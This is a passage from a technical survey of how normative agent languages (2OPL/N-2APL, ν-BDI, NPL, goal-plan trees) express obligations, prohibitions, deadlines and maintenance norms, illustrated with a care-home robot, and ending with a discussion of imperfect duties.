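Cancelling can also postpone a deadline forever, as when a teacher keeps telling the children to be back in 10 minutes. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk rule this out by requiring every chain of shifts to be finite. Given that requirement, they prove that if norms cancel only themselves, an agent that never fulfils an obligation eventually violates it. They state the requirement but leave the algorithm for tracking obligations to future work, so a programmer would have to enforce the limit, for instance by allowing at most two extensions.

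### Debts and wedding cakes

An agent that misses a deadline has violated the norm, but it may or may not still have to act. In examples from Governatori and colleagues, a customer who has not paid an invoice after 30 days still owes the money, but a baker who has not delivered a cake by the wedding no longer has to, because the guests have no use for it.

In their rules, the customer's obligation to pay starts when the invoice arrives and has no end date. Payment ends it, and a separate rule records a violation if it is still in force on day 31. The baker's obligation to deliver the cake runs only from the order to the wedding. The deadline therefore ends the baker's obligation, whereas a customer who misses the payment deadline still has to pay.

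Governatori and colleagues also ask whether a violation carries an explicit sanction. Combining the two choices gives four types of achievement obligation:

| | Persists after the deadline | Lapses at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sanction | late payment, with a fine | wedding cake, which the customer need not pay for |
| No explicit sanction | late payment, without a fine | dinner guests, who must arrive before dinner |

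The late guests miss their dinner, which is enough to deter lateness. H2 ends at its deadline in any case, so only the sanction is left to decide. A sanction can itself be an obligation. For example, the customer must pay a fine, so the fine may need its own deadline and another sanction if the customer misses it. Governatori and colleagues call the result a cascade of obligations.

H1 should usually persist after its deadline, because Ann still wants her painkiller at 15:21. For some medicines, however, the obligation should lapse, and the sanction should include telling the nurse about the missed dose. If the robot fails to bring Cora's lunchtime tablet and the obligation persists, it might deliver the tablet at 17:55, just before the one she takes with supper. H3 should also lapse, at midnight. If it persisted, the robot would start the next day owing two visits, and a second visit on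 Tuesday would not repair Monday's loneliness.

Governatori and colleagues do not include fulfilment before the trigger in their typology. Their rules for the invoice imply that a customer who pays the day before it arrives still owes the full amount, because only a payment made while the obligation is in force ends it. Under Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's definition, no obligation arises if its content already holds when the trigger occurs, so the same customer owes nothing if the content is "the customer has paid".

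Neither answer is right for every norm. If H1's content includes the specific request, as in "delivered(request 17)", leftover tablets do not count, but neither does a painkiller that a nurse brings at 14:58, two minutes before Ann's request. To avoid a double dose, the home would need another rule that matches recent deliveries to new requests.

### How many violations a blocked hallway makes

The total sanction depends on the size of each sanction and on what counts as one violation. Suppose that the robot loses 2 points for each violation of H2, and its program weighs this loss against the value of its other tasks. One evening goes as follows.

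- At 21:12 the robot leaves the laundry trolley in the hallway. It takes the trolley away at 21:27.
- At 21:42 Ben leaves his walking frame there.
- At 21:47 the robot parks the trolley beside the frame.
- At 21:52 the robot removes both.

A monitor checks the hallway every five minutes, and finds it blocked at 21:15, 21:20, 21:25, 21:45 and 21:50.

| Counting rule | What counts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
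| Once per period | the first failure, at 21:15 | 2 points |
| Every bad state | the five checks with a blocked hallway | 10 points |
| Every act that causes the breach | the robot's acts at 21:12 and 21:47 | 4 points |

Counting a violation only once follows from Broersen's treatment of maintenance obligations. Broersen rewrites them as achievement obligations by swapping the conditions, so "keep the hallway clear until 22:00" becomes "22:00 must come before the hallway is first blocked". The bad consequence ξ then occurs only at the first failure. Once the robot has lost its 2 points at 21:15, it has no reason under H2 to clear the hallway for the rest of the evening.

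Governatori and colleagues record a violation at every instant when the obligation is in force and its content is false, and DeoTEL does the same. This rule gives the robot a reason to clear the hallway as fast as it can. The rule also penalizes the robot 4 points for a frame that Ben left there.

Counting acts is the natural rule for prohibitions in N-2APL, which concern only the agent's own plans. Under this rule, the robot loses no points for Ben's frame. It loses 2 points for leaving the trolley in the hallway at 21:47, although the hallway was already blocked. But the penalty is the same whether the trolley stays there for one minute or all evening, so the robot has no reason to hurry back for it.

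When the monitor counts violating states, the total penalty depends on how often it checks. If it checked every minute instead of every five, it would find a blocked hallway about 25 times and impose a 50-point penalty for the same evening. A busy robot might then neglect Ann's painkiller to keep the hallway clear, just because someone installed a faster sensor. The home can avoid this by basing the penalty on time instead of the number of checks. At 0.4 points a minute, the penalty for the 25 blocked minutes is 10 points, however often the monitor checks.

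Missed deadlines for achievement norms raise the same question. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk attach a violation label to every state after a missed deadline, even after the agent has acted. They keep the deadline in the label so that a sanction can depend on the delay, as when a teacher takes marks off an assignment for each day it is late. A program that sanctioned the robot for every labelled state would keep sanctioning it for Ann's late painkiller long after she had taken it. The program should instead base the sanction on the time between the deadline and the delivery.

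### Commitments that allow for repair

The robot breaches H2 at the first check that finds Ben's frame, however quickly it reacts and whether the program counts the violation once or in every state. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Maintenance commitments*, argue that this misdescribes many real promises. Their main example is a gardener who promises to keep a homeowner's lawn green. The lawn occasionally turns brown, and the gardener treats it until it is green again. If the promise means "always green", the gardener breaks it on the first brown day. They make the same point about a borrower who misses a mortgage payment and makes it up later with a penalty, and about a manufacturer that services an aircraft engine when it wears out.

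Their objection is strongest against formulas that give one verdict for a whole run and rules such as Broersen's that stop at the first failure. A norm that counts every bad state as a violation also continues after a failure, and quicker repair means fewer violations. The remaining disagreement is whether a brown lawn is a violation at all.

Telang and colleagues hold that it is not, as long as the gardener restores it. They define a maintenance commitment as a promise from one agent to another:

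S(x, y, l, m, d, f)

The debtor x promises the creditor y that, once the antecedent l is true, x will keep the condition m true until the discharge condition d is true. The commitment fails if f becomes true. For the gardener, l is "the parties have agreed a contract", m is "the lawn is green", d is "the contract has expired" and f is "the lawn is dead". For H2, the robot could promise the home that it will keep the hallway clear from the start of the evening until 22:00, with "someone has tripped" as f.

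After its creation, the commitment moves between the following states:

- **Conditional**: l is not yet true, so the debtor has nothing to maintain.
- **Detached**: l is true and m holds.
- **Sustain**: m has become false, and the debtor should restore it. If the debtor succeeds, the commitment returns to Detached.
- **Satisfied**: d has become true.
- **Violated**: f has become true during Sustain, or the debtor has cancelled the commitment after l became true.
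- **Expired**: l can no longer become true.
- **Terminated**: the creditor has released the debtor, or the debtor has cancelled while the commitment was still Conditional.

On the evening with the trolley and the frame, the commitment enters Sustain at 21:12 and returns to Detached at 21:27. It enters Sustain again at 21:42, returns to Detached at 21:52, and is Satisfied at 22:00. The penalty is zero if nobody trips.

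### Restorative and preventive goals

The robot needs goals to act on the commitment, and Telang and colleagues give agents optional "practical rules" for adopting them. While the commitment is Detached, one rule has the debtor adopt a maintenance goal M(x, m, s, f), where s and f are the goal's success and failure conditions. Once the debtor has activated this goal, it stays in the Monitoring state as long as m holds, and the agent does nothing about it. If m becomes false, the maintenance goal moves to the Active state, and another rule creates an achievement goal to make m true again. When Ben leaves his frame in the hallway, the robot gets the goal "the hallway is clear" and picks a plan for it, as it would for a delivery. Moving the frame completes the achievement goal, but the maintenance goal returns to Monitoring and can lead to another achievement goal if Ben puts the frame back.

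These achievement goals are restorative, or reactive: they appear after the condition has failed. An agent can also act beforehand. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, a shorter version from 2021, include a lookahead mechanism π, which the agent's designer must supply. The agent adopts a preventive goal when

B ⊨ m ∧ π(¬m)

that is, when it believes that m holds now but will become false unless it acts. If Ben usually leaves his frame in the hallway after the evening news, the robot could bring the frame to his armchair before the programme ends. The 2023 article mentions preventive goals but does not develop them further.

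*Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, an earlier technical report (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014), gives more detail on both kinds of goal. In it, a predicted failure moves the commitment itself to Sustain, even though m is still true. If a restorative or preventive goal fails, the agent tries again, unless the designer makes a single failed attempt the failure condition. Only the debtor's beliefs trigger the change of state, so if Ann sees the frame while the robot is in Cora's room, the commitment stays Detached until Ann tells the robot.

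Prevention also has drawbacks. Each trip to Ben's armchair takes time that the robot could spend on Ann's painkiller, and on some evenings Ben would have left the frame in his room anyway. Restoration avoids wasted trips, but the hallway will sometimes be blocked. The case for prevention gets stronger as the lookahead mechanism improves.

### What the theorems guarantee

Telang and colleagues support their design with proofs and a worked example from the aerospace industry rather than experiments. In the example, a manufacturer commits to keeping an airline's engine running until the contract expires. When the engine stops, the commitment moves to Sustain and the manufacturer adopts a goal to restore the engine. The commitment returns to Detached once the engine runs again. A separate commitment requires the manufacturer to pay a penalty if it violates the first one. Their earlier model had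 only achievement commitments, so they had to use separately numbered goals and commitments for each round of maintenance. In the new design, a single maintenance commitment covers the whole contract.

Their four theorems concern the bookkeeping of goals and commitments:

1. A commitment does not stay in Sustain forever, provided that the debtor gives up on restoring m after finitely many failed attempts.
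2. If an agent's goals and commitments stop fitting together, they fit together again at some later point. A lapsed commitment with no goal to repair it is one example of a bad fit.
3. If an agent has a maintenance goal, the agents create the minimal sets of goals and commitments needed to maintain its condition.
4. The same is true if an agent has a maintenance commitment.

The theorems rely on the strong assumptions that all agents observe the same facts correctly, their goals never conflict, and every achievement goal eventually succeeds or ends in some other way. The model also omits the agents' physical actions, so the theorems do not establish that the hallway ever becomes clear. The first theorem still holds if a robot tries to move the frame, fails three times and records a violation. Two clauses in the printed definition of coherence contradict each other, which matters to anyone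 implementing it. One pairs a Detached commitment with a goal in Monitoring, and the other pairs Monitoring with Sustain. The second was presumably meant to have "Active", as a parallel clause does.

### When "always" is the better reading

If a commitment allows repair, its strictness depends on its failure condition. If the failure condition f is "someone has tripped", the robot could ignore Ben's frame from 21:42 onwards. At 22:00 the discharge condition becomes true, and under the rules of Telang and colleagues the commitment moves from Sustain to Satisfied, even though the frame is still in the hallway. The robot could also leave the hallway blocked for 55 minutes of every hour without violating the commitment. Both cases violate H2 if it is read as "always".

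The obvious remedy is a time limit on repairs. Telang and colleagues leave explicit time in commitments to future work, but a programmer can have an external timer report "the hallway has been blocked for three minutes" as a fact, and use that fact as f. Because Violated is a final state, the commitment would then end the first time the hallway stayed blocked for three minutes, and the home would need another norm for the rest of the evening.

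"Always" is also the right reading when a violation cannot be repaired, as with Cora's privacy. Under a version of P1 that allowed repair, the robot's intrusion would count as repaired once the robot left the bathroom. "Always" is likewise right for a ventilator that must not stop or a secret that must not leak.

For H2, the home can combine the two readings. It can forbid the robot to put anything in the hallway before 22:00 and charge for each act, because the robot controls its own trolley. For obstacles that other people leave, it can add a repair norm in the notation of Hindriks and van Riemsdijk:

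(hallway blocked, hallway clear, 3 minutes)

This norm should persist after its deadline, because the frame is still dangerous. It must also block itself. The hallway stays blocked from one check to the next, so if the norm cancelled itself instead, the robot would get another three minutes at each check.

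## How BDI languages write and carry out each kind of norm

Once the meanings of the home's norms H1, H2 and P1 are settled, a programmer has to write them in a language that a BDI agent can run. The languages differ mainly in what the agent does after receiving a norm. It may edit its plan library, adopt a goal, rank its plans, or treat compliance as a choice between plans. H2 is the difficult one in every language because none has a built-in obligation to keep something true.

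### Adding plans and suppressing plans

AgentSpeak(L) is a BDI language whose programs consist mainly of beliefs and plans, and the widely used Jason platform runs an extended version of it. Meneguzzi and Luck's Normative AgentSpeak(L), from 2009, lets an agent edit its own plan library while it runs. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, explains that the agent receives norms as ordinary perceptions and can ignore them. The agent adds a plan to accomplish each obligation it accepts, and when it accepts a prohibition, it scans its library and suppresses the plans that would violate that prohibition. These changes follow the norm's activation and expiry conditions.

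H1 fits this scheme well. When Ann asks for a painkiller, the robot gains the goal has(Ann, m) and a plan for reaching it. The home could also oblige the robot to perform an action, such as calling the nurse, and the new plan would contain that action. P1 is easiest to write as a ban on an action. When the sensor reports that Cora is in the bathroom, the robot suppresses every plan that contains enter(bathroom), and it restores them when she leaves. To follow a ban on a state, such as being in the bathroom, the robot would also have to know which of its plans lead to that state.

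For H2, the home can forbid the state "the hallway is blocked" until 22:00. The robot then suppresses its plan for parking the trolley there, but it has no reason to move Ben's walking frame. AgentSpeak plans can respond to new beliefs, so an ordinary plan can make the robot clear the hallway when it comes to believe that the hallway is blocked. This also works in other languages based on AgentSpeak. But the duty to clear the hallway is then part of a plan and not a norm, so nothing records a violation if the robot is slow.

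Suppressing plans is a blunt method. Meneguzzi and colleagues report that a norm can cover only either one very specific instance of a plan or all of its instances. If the robot has a single plan for delivering medicine to any room, a ban on entering the bathroom may also stop deliveries to the bedrooms. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, add that the agent cannot deliberately violate a norm. The robot can ignore a norm when the norm arrives, but once it has suppressed its bathroom plans, it has no plan left for going in to help Cora after a fall.

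### A goal with a deadline and a list of forbidden effects

N-2APL leaves the plan library alone and works with goals and priorities. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, built the first implementation and connected it to 2OPL, a language for programming the organisation that issues the norms. In 2OPL, H1 looks like this:

```
norm(h1, (requested(ann, M)),
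     obligation(robot, [has(ann, M)], 1200000, [late(ann, M)]))
```

The condition, addressee, content, deadline and sanction follow the label h1, as in the tuple for H1. The deadline is measured in milliseconds from when the norm comes into force, and the sanction is a fact recording that the delivery is late.

When Ann asks at 15:00, 2OPL writes the detached obligation into a store of facts that all the programs share, and the robot receives a notification. To reach the resulting goal, has(ann, painkiller), the robot needs a planning rule, which consists of a goal, a condition on the robot's beliefs, a plan, and the time that the plan takes:

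has(ann, M) ← in_cabinet(M) | fetch(M); deliver(M, ann) : 12 minutes

A scheduler uses the priority of avoiding late(ann, M) to decide whether the delivery fits among the robot's other plans.

The scheduler drops any plan that would miss its deadline. Alechina and colleagues reason that continuing would be irrational because the agent will incur the sanction anyway. This is wrong for H1, which should persist after its deadline. A robot delayed in the hallway would abandon the delivery with the tablet already on its tray. The home can fix this by adding a second norm with late(ann, M) as its precondition, because 2OPL adds sanctions to the facts that can trigger norms.

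Prohibitions in N-2APL cannot have an end time. Alechina and colleagues prove that prohibitions with real-time deadlines would make the agent's deliberation intractable. If a prohibition ends at 22:00, a plan that violates it now may no longer violate it at 22:01, so the scheduler would have to account for earliest starting times as well as deadlines. That scheduling problem is strongly NP-complete.

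For P1, suppose the organisation forbade in(robot, bathroom) each time Cora went in. The ban would never lapse, so the robot could not clean the bathroom after she had left. A programmer can instead invent a separate effect, intruded(bathroom), and forbid it permanently. The implementation of Dybalova and colleagues requires every external action to list its expected results. The programmer would therefore write one action for entering an empty bathroom and another for entering an occupied one, and list intruded(bathroom) only under the second. The agent consults these lists when it chooses its plans. If Cora goes in after the robot has decided to mop, the list still describes an empty room, so the mopping plan must itself check that the bathroom is empty just before the robot enters.

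As a prohibition, H2 would bind the robot after 22:00 too, and it would never make the robot move Ben's frame. The repair norm that gives the robot three minutes to clear a blockage works better. It turns H2 into a series of achievement obligations, which N-2APL handles in the same way as H1. However, a two-minute blockage then carries no penalty, even if the robot caused it. The programmer should test whether 2OPL issues a new obligation when the hallway is still blocked after three minutes, because the robot will have dropped the old one.

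### Simulating a plan before choosing it

In ν-BDI (the Greek letter nu, pronounced roughly like "new"), a later design by Meneguzzi and colleagues, agents keep all their plans and compare how well each would comply. A norm has four parts: what it requires or forbids, an activation condition, an expiry condition and an identifier. P1 could look like this:

⟨F_robot enter(R), bathroom(R) ∧ occupied(R), ¬occupied(R), P1⟩

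R stands for any room. When Cora goes into bathroom 2, the agent derives a specific norm against entering it, and deletes that norm when she leaves. A norm can also constrain its variables, so one norm can cover rooms 4 to 6, for example. The robot can therefore keep using its one delivery plan for the bedrooms.

*Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier version that attaches the constraints to the steps of plans. If the robot must not enter bathroom 2, the step enter(R) gets the constraint R ≠ 2, and the robot can adopt the plan only for other rooms. An obligation's constraints go onto the step unchanged, and a prohibition's constraints are negated first. When a prohibition has several constraints, the 2012 algorithm, read literally, negates each one separately and joins the results with "and". A ban on rooms 4 to 6 would then require R to be both below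 4 and above 6, which rules out every room, so an implementer should join the results with "or" instead.

The 2015 version simulates each plan instead. Its example has five areas, of which area 1 is at high risk from a flood. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to a second area, and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. The other requires the emergency services to come from area 2, 3 or 4. Neither norm is in force at the start, but isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, and this activates the ban. An agent that compared the plan only with the norms in force at the start would miss the problem. ν-BDI therefore applies the effects of each step to a copy of the agent's beliefs, updates the norms after each step, and counts the violations and fulfilments at the end. It then computes

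utility = base utility + (fulfilments × f_w) − (violations × v_w)

where f_w and v_w are weights. With a base utility of 0 and both weights at 1, the six ways of carrying out the plan score as follows:

| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send from areas 2–4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
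| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent picks the fourth option. The formula gives all norms the same weight, so a robot using it as printed would treat walking in on Cora as no worse than bringing a painkiller late.

Meneguzzi and colleagues write that they tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation and that the computation required stays within reasonable bounds. Their manuscript gives no running times or other measurements and leaves a detailed complexity analysis to future work. The evacuation example explains the ranking well, but it does not show whether a robot could simulate all its plans quickly enough.

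H1 looks simple in this notation:

⟨O_robot has(Ann, M), requested(Ann, M), overdue(Ann, M), H1⟩

A clock outside the agent has to make overdue(Ann, M) true at 15:20. The simulation applies only the effects of the robot's own actions and doesn't advance time, so a 40-minute cleaning plan looks harmless even though Ann's deadline falls in the middle of it. The obligation also doesn't create a goal. The agent uses it only to rank plans that some event has already triggered, so the programmer must write a plan that responds to Ann's request.

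For H2, Meneguzzi and colleagues say that maintenance obligations would need only a straightforward change to their definitions of compliance, but they cover achievement obligations and leave the change to future work. In the meantime, the programmer can forbid the agent to hold the belief that the hallway is blocked:

⟨F_robot blocked(hallway), evening, ¬evening, H2⟩

Unlike an N-2APL prohibition, this ban applies no matter who blocks the hallway. When the robot sees Ben's frame at 21:42, it records a violation. It stops checking a prohibition after the first violation, so it records only one and gains nothing under H2 by clearing the hallway. If a frame was already there when the evening began, the definition counts it as a violation, but the algorithm does not, because it checks only newly added beliefs.

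### The "maintenance condition" in NPL

The Normative Programming Language (NPL) usually runs outside the agents. Its interpreter reads facts about the environment and produces obligations, violations and sanctions as further facts. Developers use it with Moise, a model for describing the roles and duties in an organisation, and with JaCaMo, a platform that combines Moise with Jason agents. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, extend it to NPL(s), which has separate rules for sanctions, and put the interpreter inside the agent. H1 could look like this in NPL(s):

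```
norm h1 : requested(ann, M)
   -> obligation(robot, requested(ann, M), has(ann, M), `20 minutes`)
   if unfulfilled: late(ann, M) .

sanction-rule late(P, M) : not emergency(robot)
   -> sanction(robot, incident_report(P, M)) .
```

The obligation has four fields. The first names the robot, the third gives the state to bring about, and the fourth is the deadline. The documentation from moise-lang, the project behind NPL, labels the second field "while". Yan and colleagues call it the "maintenance condition", which could easily mislead someone who is trying to write a maintenance norm. The field holds the condition that keeps the obligation in force. It does not hold something that the agent must maintain. An obligation starts out active and ends in one of three ways:

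- It becomes **fulfilled** when the state in the third field becomes true.
- It becomes **unfulfilled** when the deadline arrives first.
- It becomes **inactive** when the condition in the second field becomes false.

In H1, the second field lets the robot stop if Ann withdraws her request, because requested(ann, M) then becomes false and the obligation becomes inactive.

A programmer who takes "maintenance condition" at face value when encoding H2 would wrongly write clear(hallway) in the second field. When Ben leaves his frame in the hallway at 21:42, clear(hallway) becomes false and the obligation becomes inactive. NPL would therefore cancel the robot's duty just when the robot needed to act, and it would record no violation. Putting clear(hallway) in the third field does not help either, because the robot would fulfil the obligation as soon as the hallway was clear and would have no duty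 for the rest of the evening.

The repair norm gives a usable version:

```
norm h2 : evening & blocked(hallway)
   -> obligation(robot, evening, clear(hallway), `3 minutes`) .
```

The obligation lapses at 22:00, when the fact "evening" stops being true. It also ends after three minutes if the robot has not cleared the hallway, since "unfulfilled" is a final state. NPL records the failure as a fact, which can trigger a second norm, for instance one that obliges the nurse to move the frame. Late painkillers also need a second norm of this kind.

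NPL has two basic constructs, obligations and failures. A failure marks a set of facts as unacceptable, and the system should then reverse them. According to Yan and colleagues, a programmer can express a prohibition either as a failure or by obliging someone to deal with the violation. For P1, a failure works if software can reverse the facts it marks without harm. If the bathroom has an electronic lock, the norm can declare "the door is unlocked for the robot and the room is occupied" a failure, and the system can lock the door again before the robot reaches it. A failure about the robot's position would come too late for Cora, because the robot would already be in the bathroom. The grammar of NPL(s) also allows a prohibition with the same four fields as an obligation. For P1, occupied(bathroom) would suit the second field, since the ban would end when Cora left.

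In Yan and colleagues' example, Alice has three seconds to bring a value down to zero. If she fails and there is no emergency, the program creates a fine. Bob then has two seconds to apply it, and if he does not, the program creates a sanction that calls for his removal from the system. This chain is necessary because NPL creates sanctions but does not carry them out, so some agent or device has to. For the same reason, someone must be obliged to file H1's incident report.

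NPL also leaves the response to an obligation largely to the agent's programmer. In JaCaMo, a Jason agent receives an event when it has a new obligation, and it needs a plan to handle that event, such as one that adopts has(ann, M) as a goal. Winikoff and colleagues point out that JaCaMo has no mechanism for reasoning about whether to comply.

### Turning a norm into a choice between plans

A 2026 method by Winikoff and colleagues adds reasoning about norms to existing BDI platforms without changing them. N-2APL and ν-BDI need modified interpreters, as does N-Jason, which adds deadlines and priorities to Jason. Winikoff and colleagues compare seven earlier approaches and find that none can add a step to a plan, such as buying a ticket on the way to a train, to comply with a norm.

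They write norms in a format called ADICO, which Crawford and Ostrom introduced in 1995. The letters stand for attributes (whom the norm applies to), deontic (must, must not or may), aim (an action or a condition), condition (when the norm applies) and "or else" (the penalty). The method then uses goal-plan trees. Such a tree has a goal at the top, the alternative plans for reaching it underneath, and the subgoals and actions of each plan below that. The programmer proceeds in four steps:

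1. Turn each norm into a small tree of its own, with "deal with this norm" as the goal.
2. Link the agent's existing tree to the norm's tree at a point where the agent can still comply. If passengers can buy tickets only at the station, the link belongs at the station. If they can buy them online, it can come at the start of the journey.
3. Attach "valuings" to the plans, which are the properties that matter for the choice, such as speed and cost.
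4. Have the agent choose, at run time, an applicable plan to which it prefers no other.

The norm's tree follows one of two patterns, each with three plans:

| | Violate the norm | Conform | Norm does not apply to this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Must" | do nothing, and risk the penalty | do or achieve the aim, and bear its cost | do nothing |
| "Must not", with an action as the aim | do the action, and risk the penalty | do nothing | do the action |

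In the worked example, an agent has to get to work. It can walk if work is close enough, share a ride, drive if it has a car, or take public transport. Passengers on public transport must have a ticket or pay a fine. The program assigns a cost of 3 to sharing a ride, 2 to driving, 1 to a ticket and 1.5 to riding without a ticket. The last figure is the expected fine, given the chance of getting caught.

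The agent prefers faster options and takes the cheaper of two equally fast ones. If it values sustainability, it treats sustainable options as one step faster, which makes public transport equal to a car. It also multiplies the ticket price by a factor a_v, which is low if the agent likes to support public services. The agent buys the ticket when a_v = 0.5, because the ticket then counts as 0.5, but rides without one when a_v = 2, because a ticket that counts as 2 exceeds the expected fine. Its decision changes at a_v = 1.5. The costs in the norm's tree also pass up to the public transport plan, so the norm can change which means of transport the agent chooses.

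The results cover six situations. In all of them work is too far away to walk, and in all but the third the agent is a paying passenger:

| Situation | a_v | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Has a car | irrelevant | drives |
| Has no car | irrelevant | shares a ride |
| Values sustainability and does not need a ticket | irrelevant | takes public transport |
| Values sustainability | 0.5 | takes public transport and buys a ticket |
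| Values sustainability | 2 | takes public transport without a ticket |
| Values sustainability, has a car, and driving is cheaper than the ticket or the expected fine | 1 | drives |

In the last situation, an agent unaware of the norm would take public transport because it would think the journey was free. The norm's tree also lists loss of reputation as a consequence of riding without a ticket, but the preference rules compare only speed and cost, so reputation does not affect these results.

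The table confirms that the program makes the choices its designers intended in one small example they wrote themselves. Winikoff and colleagues leave a larger system and running-time measurements to future work. Their case that the method is easy to extend is stronger. For example, some passengers can buy a cheaper ticket but must carry a card to prove they qualify. This norm needs a new tree with four plans, since a passenger can violate it by having no ticket or by having a cheap ticket without the card. In the existing program, only the link and the definition of an ordinary passenger change. Another extension handles failed plans. For example, an agent sets off for the office because a norm limits working from home. If the trip fails and the agent is late for a meeting, it works from home and knowingly violates the norm.

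P1 fits the "must not" pattern. The programmer replaces every enter(R) in the robot's plans with a goal to deal with P1, and adds three plans for that goal in Jason:

```
+!p1(R) : occupied(R) & best(p1, violate) <- !enter(R).
+!p1(R) : occupied(R) & best(p1, conform) <- !wait_until_empty(R); !p1(R).
+!p1(R) : not occupied(R) & best(p1, free) <- !enter(R).
```

The part before the arrow gives the conditions under which a plan is applicable, and "best" is true if the agent prefers no other applicable plan. In the published pattern, the agent conforms by doing nothing, which is fine for a forbidden phone call. But in a delivery to the bathroom, the robot would skip the step of entering, treat it as done, and try to hand Ben his tablets from the corridor. In the second plan, the robot instead waits and then considers P1 again.

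H1 fits the "must" pattern less well. ADICO has no field for a deadline, and nothing in the tree tracks the 20 minutes. The method is also designed for agents whose own plans lead them to a norm, as taking a train leads to the ticket rule, whereas H1 begins with a request from Ann. A plan that responds to her request can pose the norm's goal, and the robot can then weigh a 12-minute delivery against an incident report, but a separate timer has to handle lateness. For H2, the "must" pattern would make the robot clear the hallway only when it reached the link, and do nothing to keep it clear afterwards.

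### Why forbidding a condition is harder than forbidding an action

Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge that the "must not" pattern covers only actions. An agent can avoid a forbidden action by noticing it in its plan, but to avoid a forbidden condition, it has to work out whether a course of action will bring that condition about before choosing it. BDI platforms check whether a plan is applicable now, but they don't calculate what will be true several steps later. For example, by the time an agent believes that it is on a train without a ticket, it has already violated the norm against this.

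Their workaround is to forbid the action that leads to the condition. "Do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "if you have no ticket, do not board". They say that the two norms are not equivalent in theory but that the substitution often works in practice.

It works for P1 as long as the robot is outside the bathroom. The home still needs the norm that gives the robot 30 seconds to leave, in case Cora walks in while it is mopping.

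The substitution is worse for H2, because many actions can block a hallway and some do so only in combination. Suppose people can get past the laundry trolley when it stands alone, but not when Ben's frame is beside it. A complete ban on the robot parking the trolley in the hallway would be stricter than H2. If the programmer forbids it only when the frame is there, the robot can park the trolley first, and Ben can then block the hallway by leaving his frame beside it, which is an action that no list of forbidden actions for the robot can include.

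N-2APL and ν-BDI have some look-ahead because their programmers describe the effects of every action. N-2APL checks each plan's listed effects separately, so it would miss two plans that block the hallway only in combination. ν-BDI starts its simulation from the agent's current beliefs, so it could predict that parking the trolley beside the frame would block the hallway if the programmer had written this effect into the parking action. It could not predict that Ben would bring the frame. Winikoff and colleagues suggest adding look-ahead planning to BDI agents, or passing summaries of actions' effects up the goal-plan tree, but warn that describing every action's effects is a significant extra burden on the programmer.

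### What each language can express

| Language or method | Direct | Needs a workaround | What the workaround loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | H1; P1 as a ban on an action | H2: suppress plans that block the hallway, and add an ordinary plan to clear it | Clearing the hallway is no longer a norm, so slowness is not a violation |
| N-2APL with 2OPL | H1, with its deadline and sanction; permanent bans on effects | P1: a special effect for intrusions. H2: an obligation to clear each blockage within three minutes | The check misses a resident who goes in after the robot has chosen its plan; short blockages cost nothing |
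| ν-BDI | P1; achievement obligations that end with an event | H1: an outside clock. H2: a ban on the belief that the hallway is blocked | The simulation does not foresee lateness; after the first violation the robot has no reason to clear the hallway |
| NPL and NPL(s) | H1, including withdrawn requests | P1: a failure that keeps the door locked. H2: an obligation to clear each blockage within three minutes | P1 depends on a lock that software controls; short blockages cost nothing |
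| Goal-plan trees | P1 as a ban on an action, with a choice to comply or not | H1: a separate timer. H2: bans on the robot's own blocking actions, and a plan to clear obstacles | The choice to comply does not take the remaining time into account; the bans are too strict or miss combinations |

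## Writing a helping norm that leaves the agent a choice

The comparison of languages leaves out H3, which requires the robot to keep one of the residents company once a day. H3 can be written as an achievement norm with a daily deadline, which is no harder than writing H1. Deciding how much to leave to the robot is harder, because the home wants its residents to have company but does not want to dictate every visit.

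### Duties with room for choice

Philosophers call a duty of this kind an imperfect duty, meaning that one must help but has some say in whom, when and how much. Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, contrasts it with the duty to repay a loan, which requires the borrower to pay a precise amount to a specific person, often at a specific time. Most people think charity requires them to give something, but not as much as they can, and not to any particular organisation.

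Schroeder illustrates the difference with two cases that Peter Singer made famous in 1972. In Rescue, you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, and you can save the child at the cost of a new $250 suit. In Aid, a $250 cheque to Oxfam would bring lasting relief to one starving person on the other side of the world. Singer argues that the duty to help is equally strong in both. People who believe in imperfect duties think you must save the child but need not send Oxfam every spare $250.

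In the home, Cora lying on the floor after a fall is a case of Rescue, and Cora spending the afternoon alone is a case of Aid. H3 suits only the case of Aid. A fall needs a separate norm with a short deadline and no choice about whom to help.

Part of the difference is how often the chance to help comes up. Portmore (2015), in *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, holds that the duty to help others does not require taking every favourable opportunity, only enough of them. In *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* (2023), Portmore separates favourable opportunities from rare "golden" ones. The chance to save a single drowning child is golden. But if there were hundreds of ponds near you, each with a drowning child, and every rescue cost $200 and another child soon took the place of the one you saved, the chance to save any given child would only be favourable. A resident's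 free afternoon is a favourable opportunity, but the evening after Ben's brother's funeral is a golden one, and the home might adopt a separate norm for evenings like that.

Schroeder sets three tests for any account of imperfect duties. The account should state precisely what the duty requires (specification), leave some discretion in cases like Aid (latitude), and explain why people can often do more than the duty requires and why the excess often has moral value (imperfection). The first two are in tension. For any sum of money, one can ask whether the duty allows a person to give less. If the answer is always yes, there is no duty. If the answer is no for some sums, the duty is to give at least the largest of them, and there is no latitude about that minimum.

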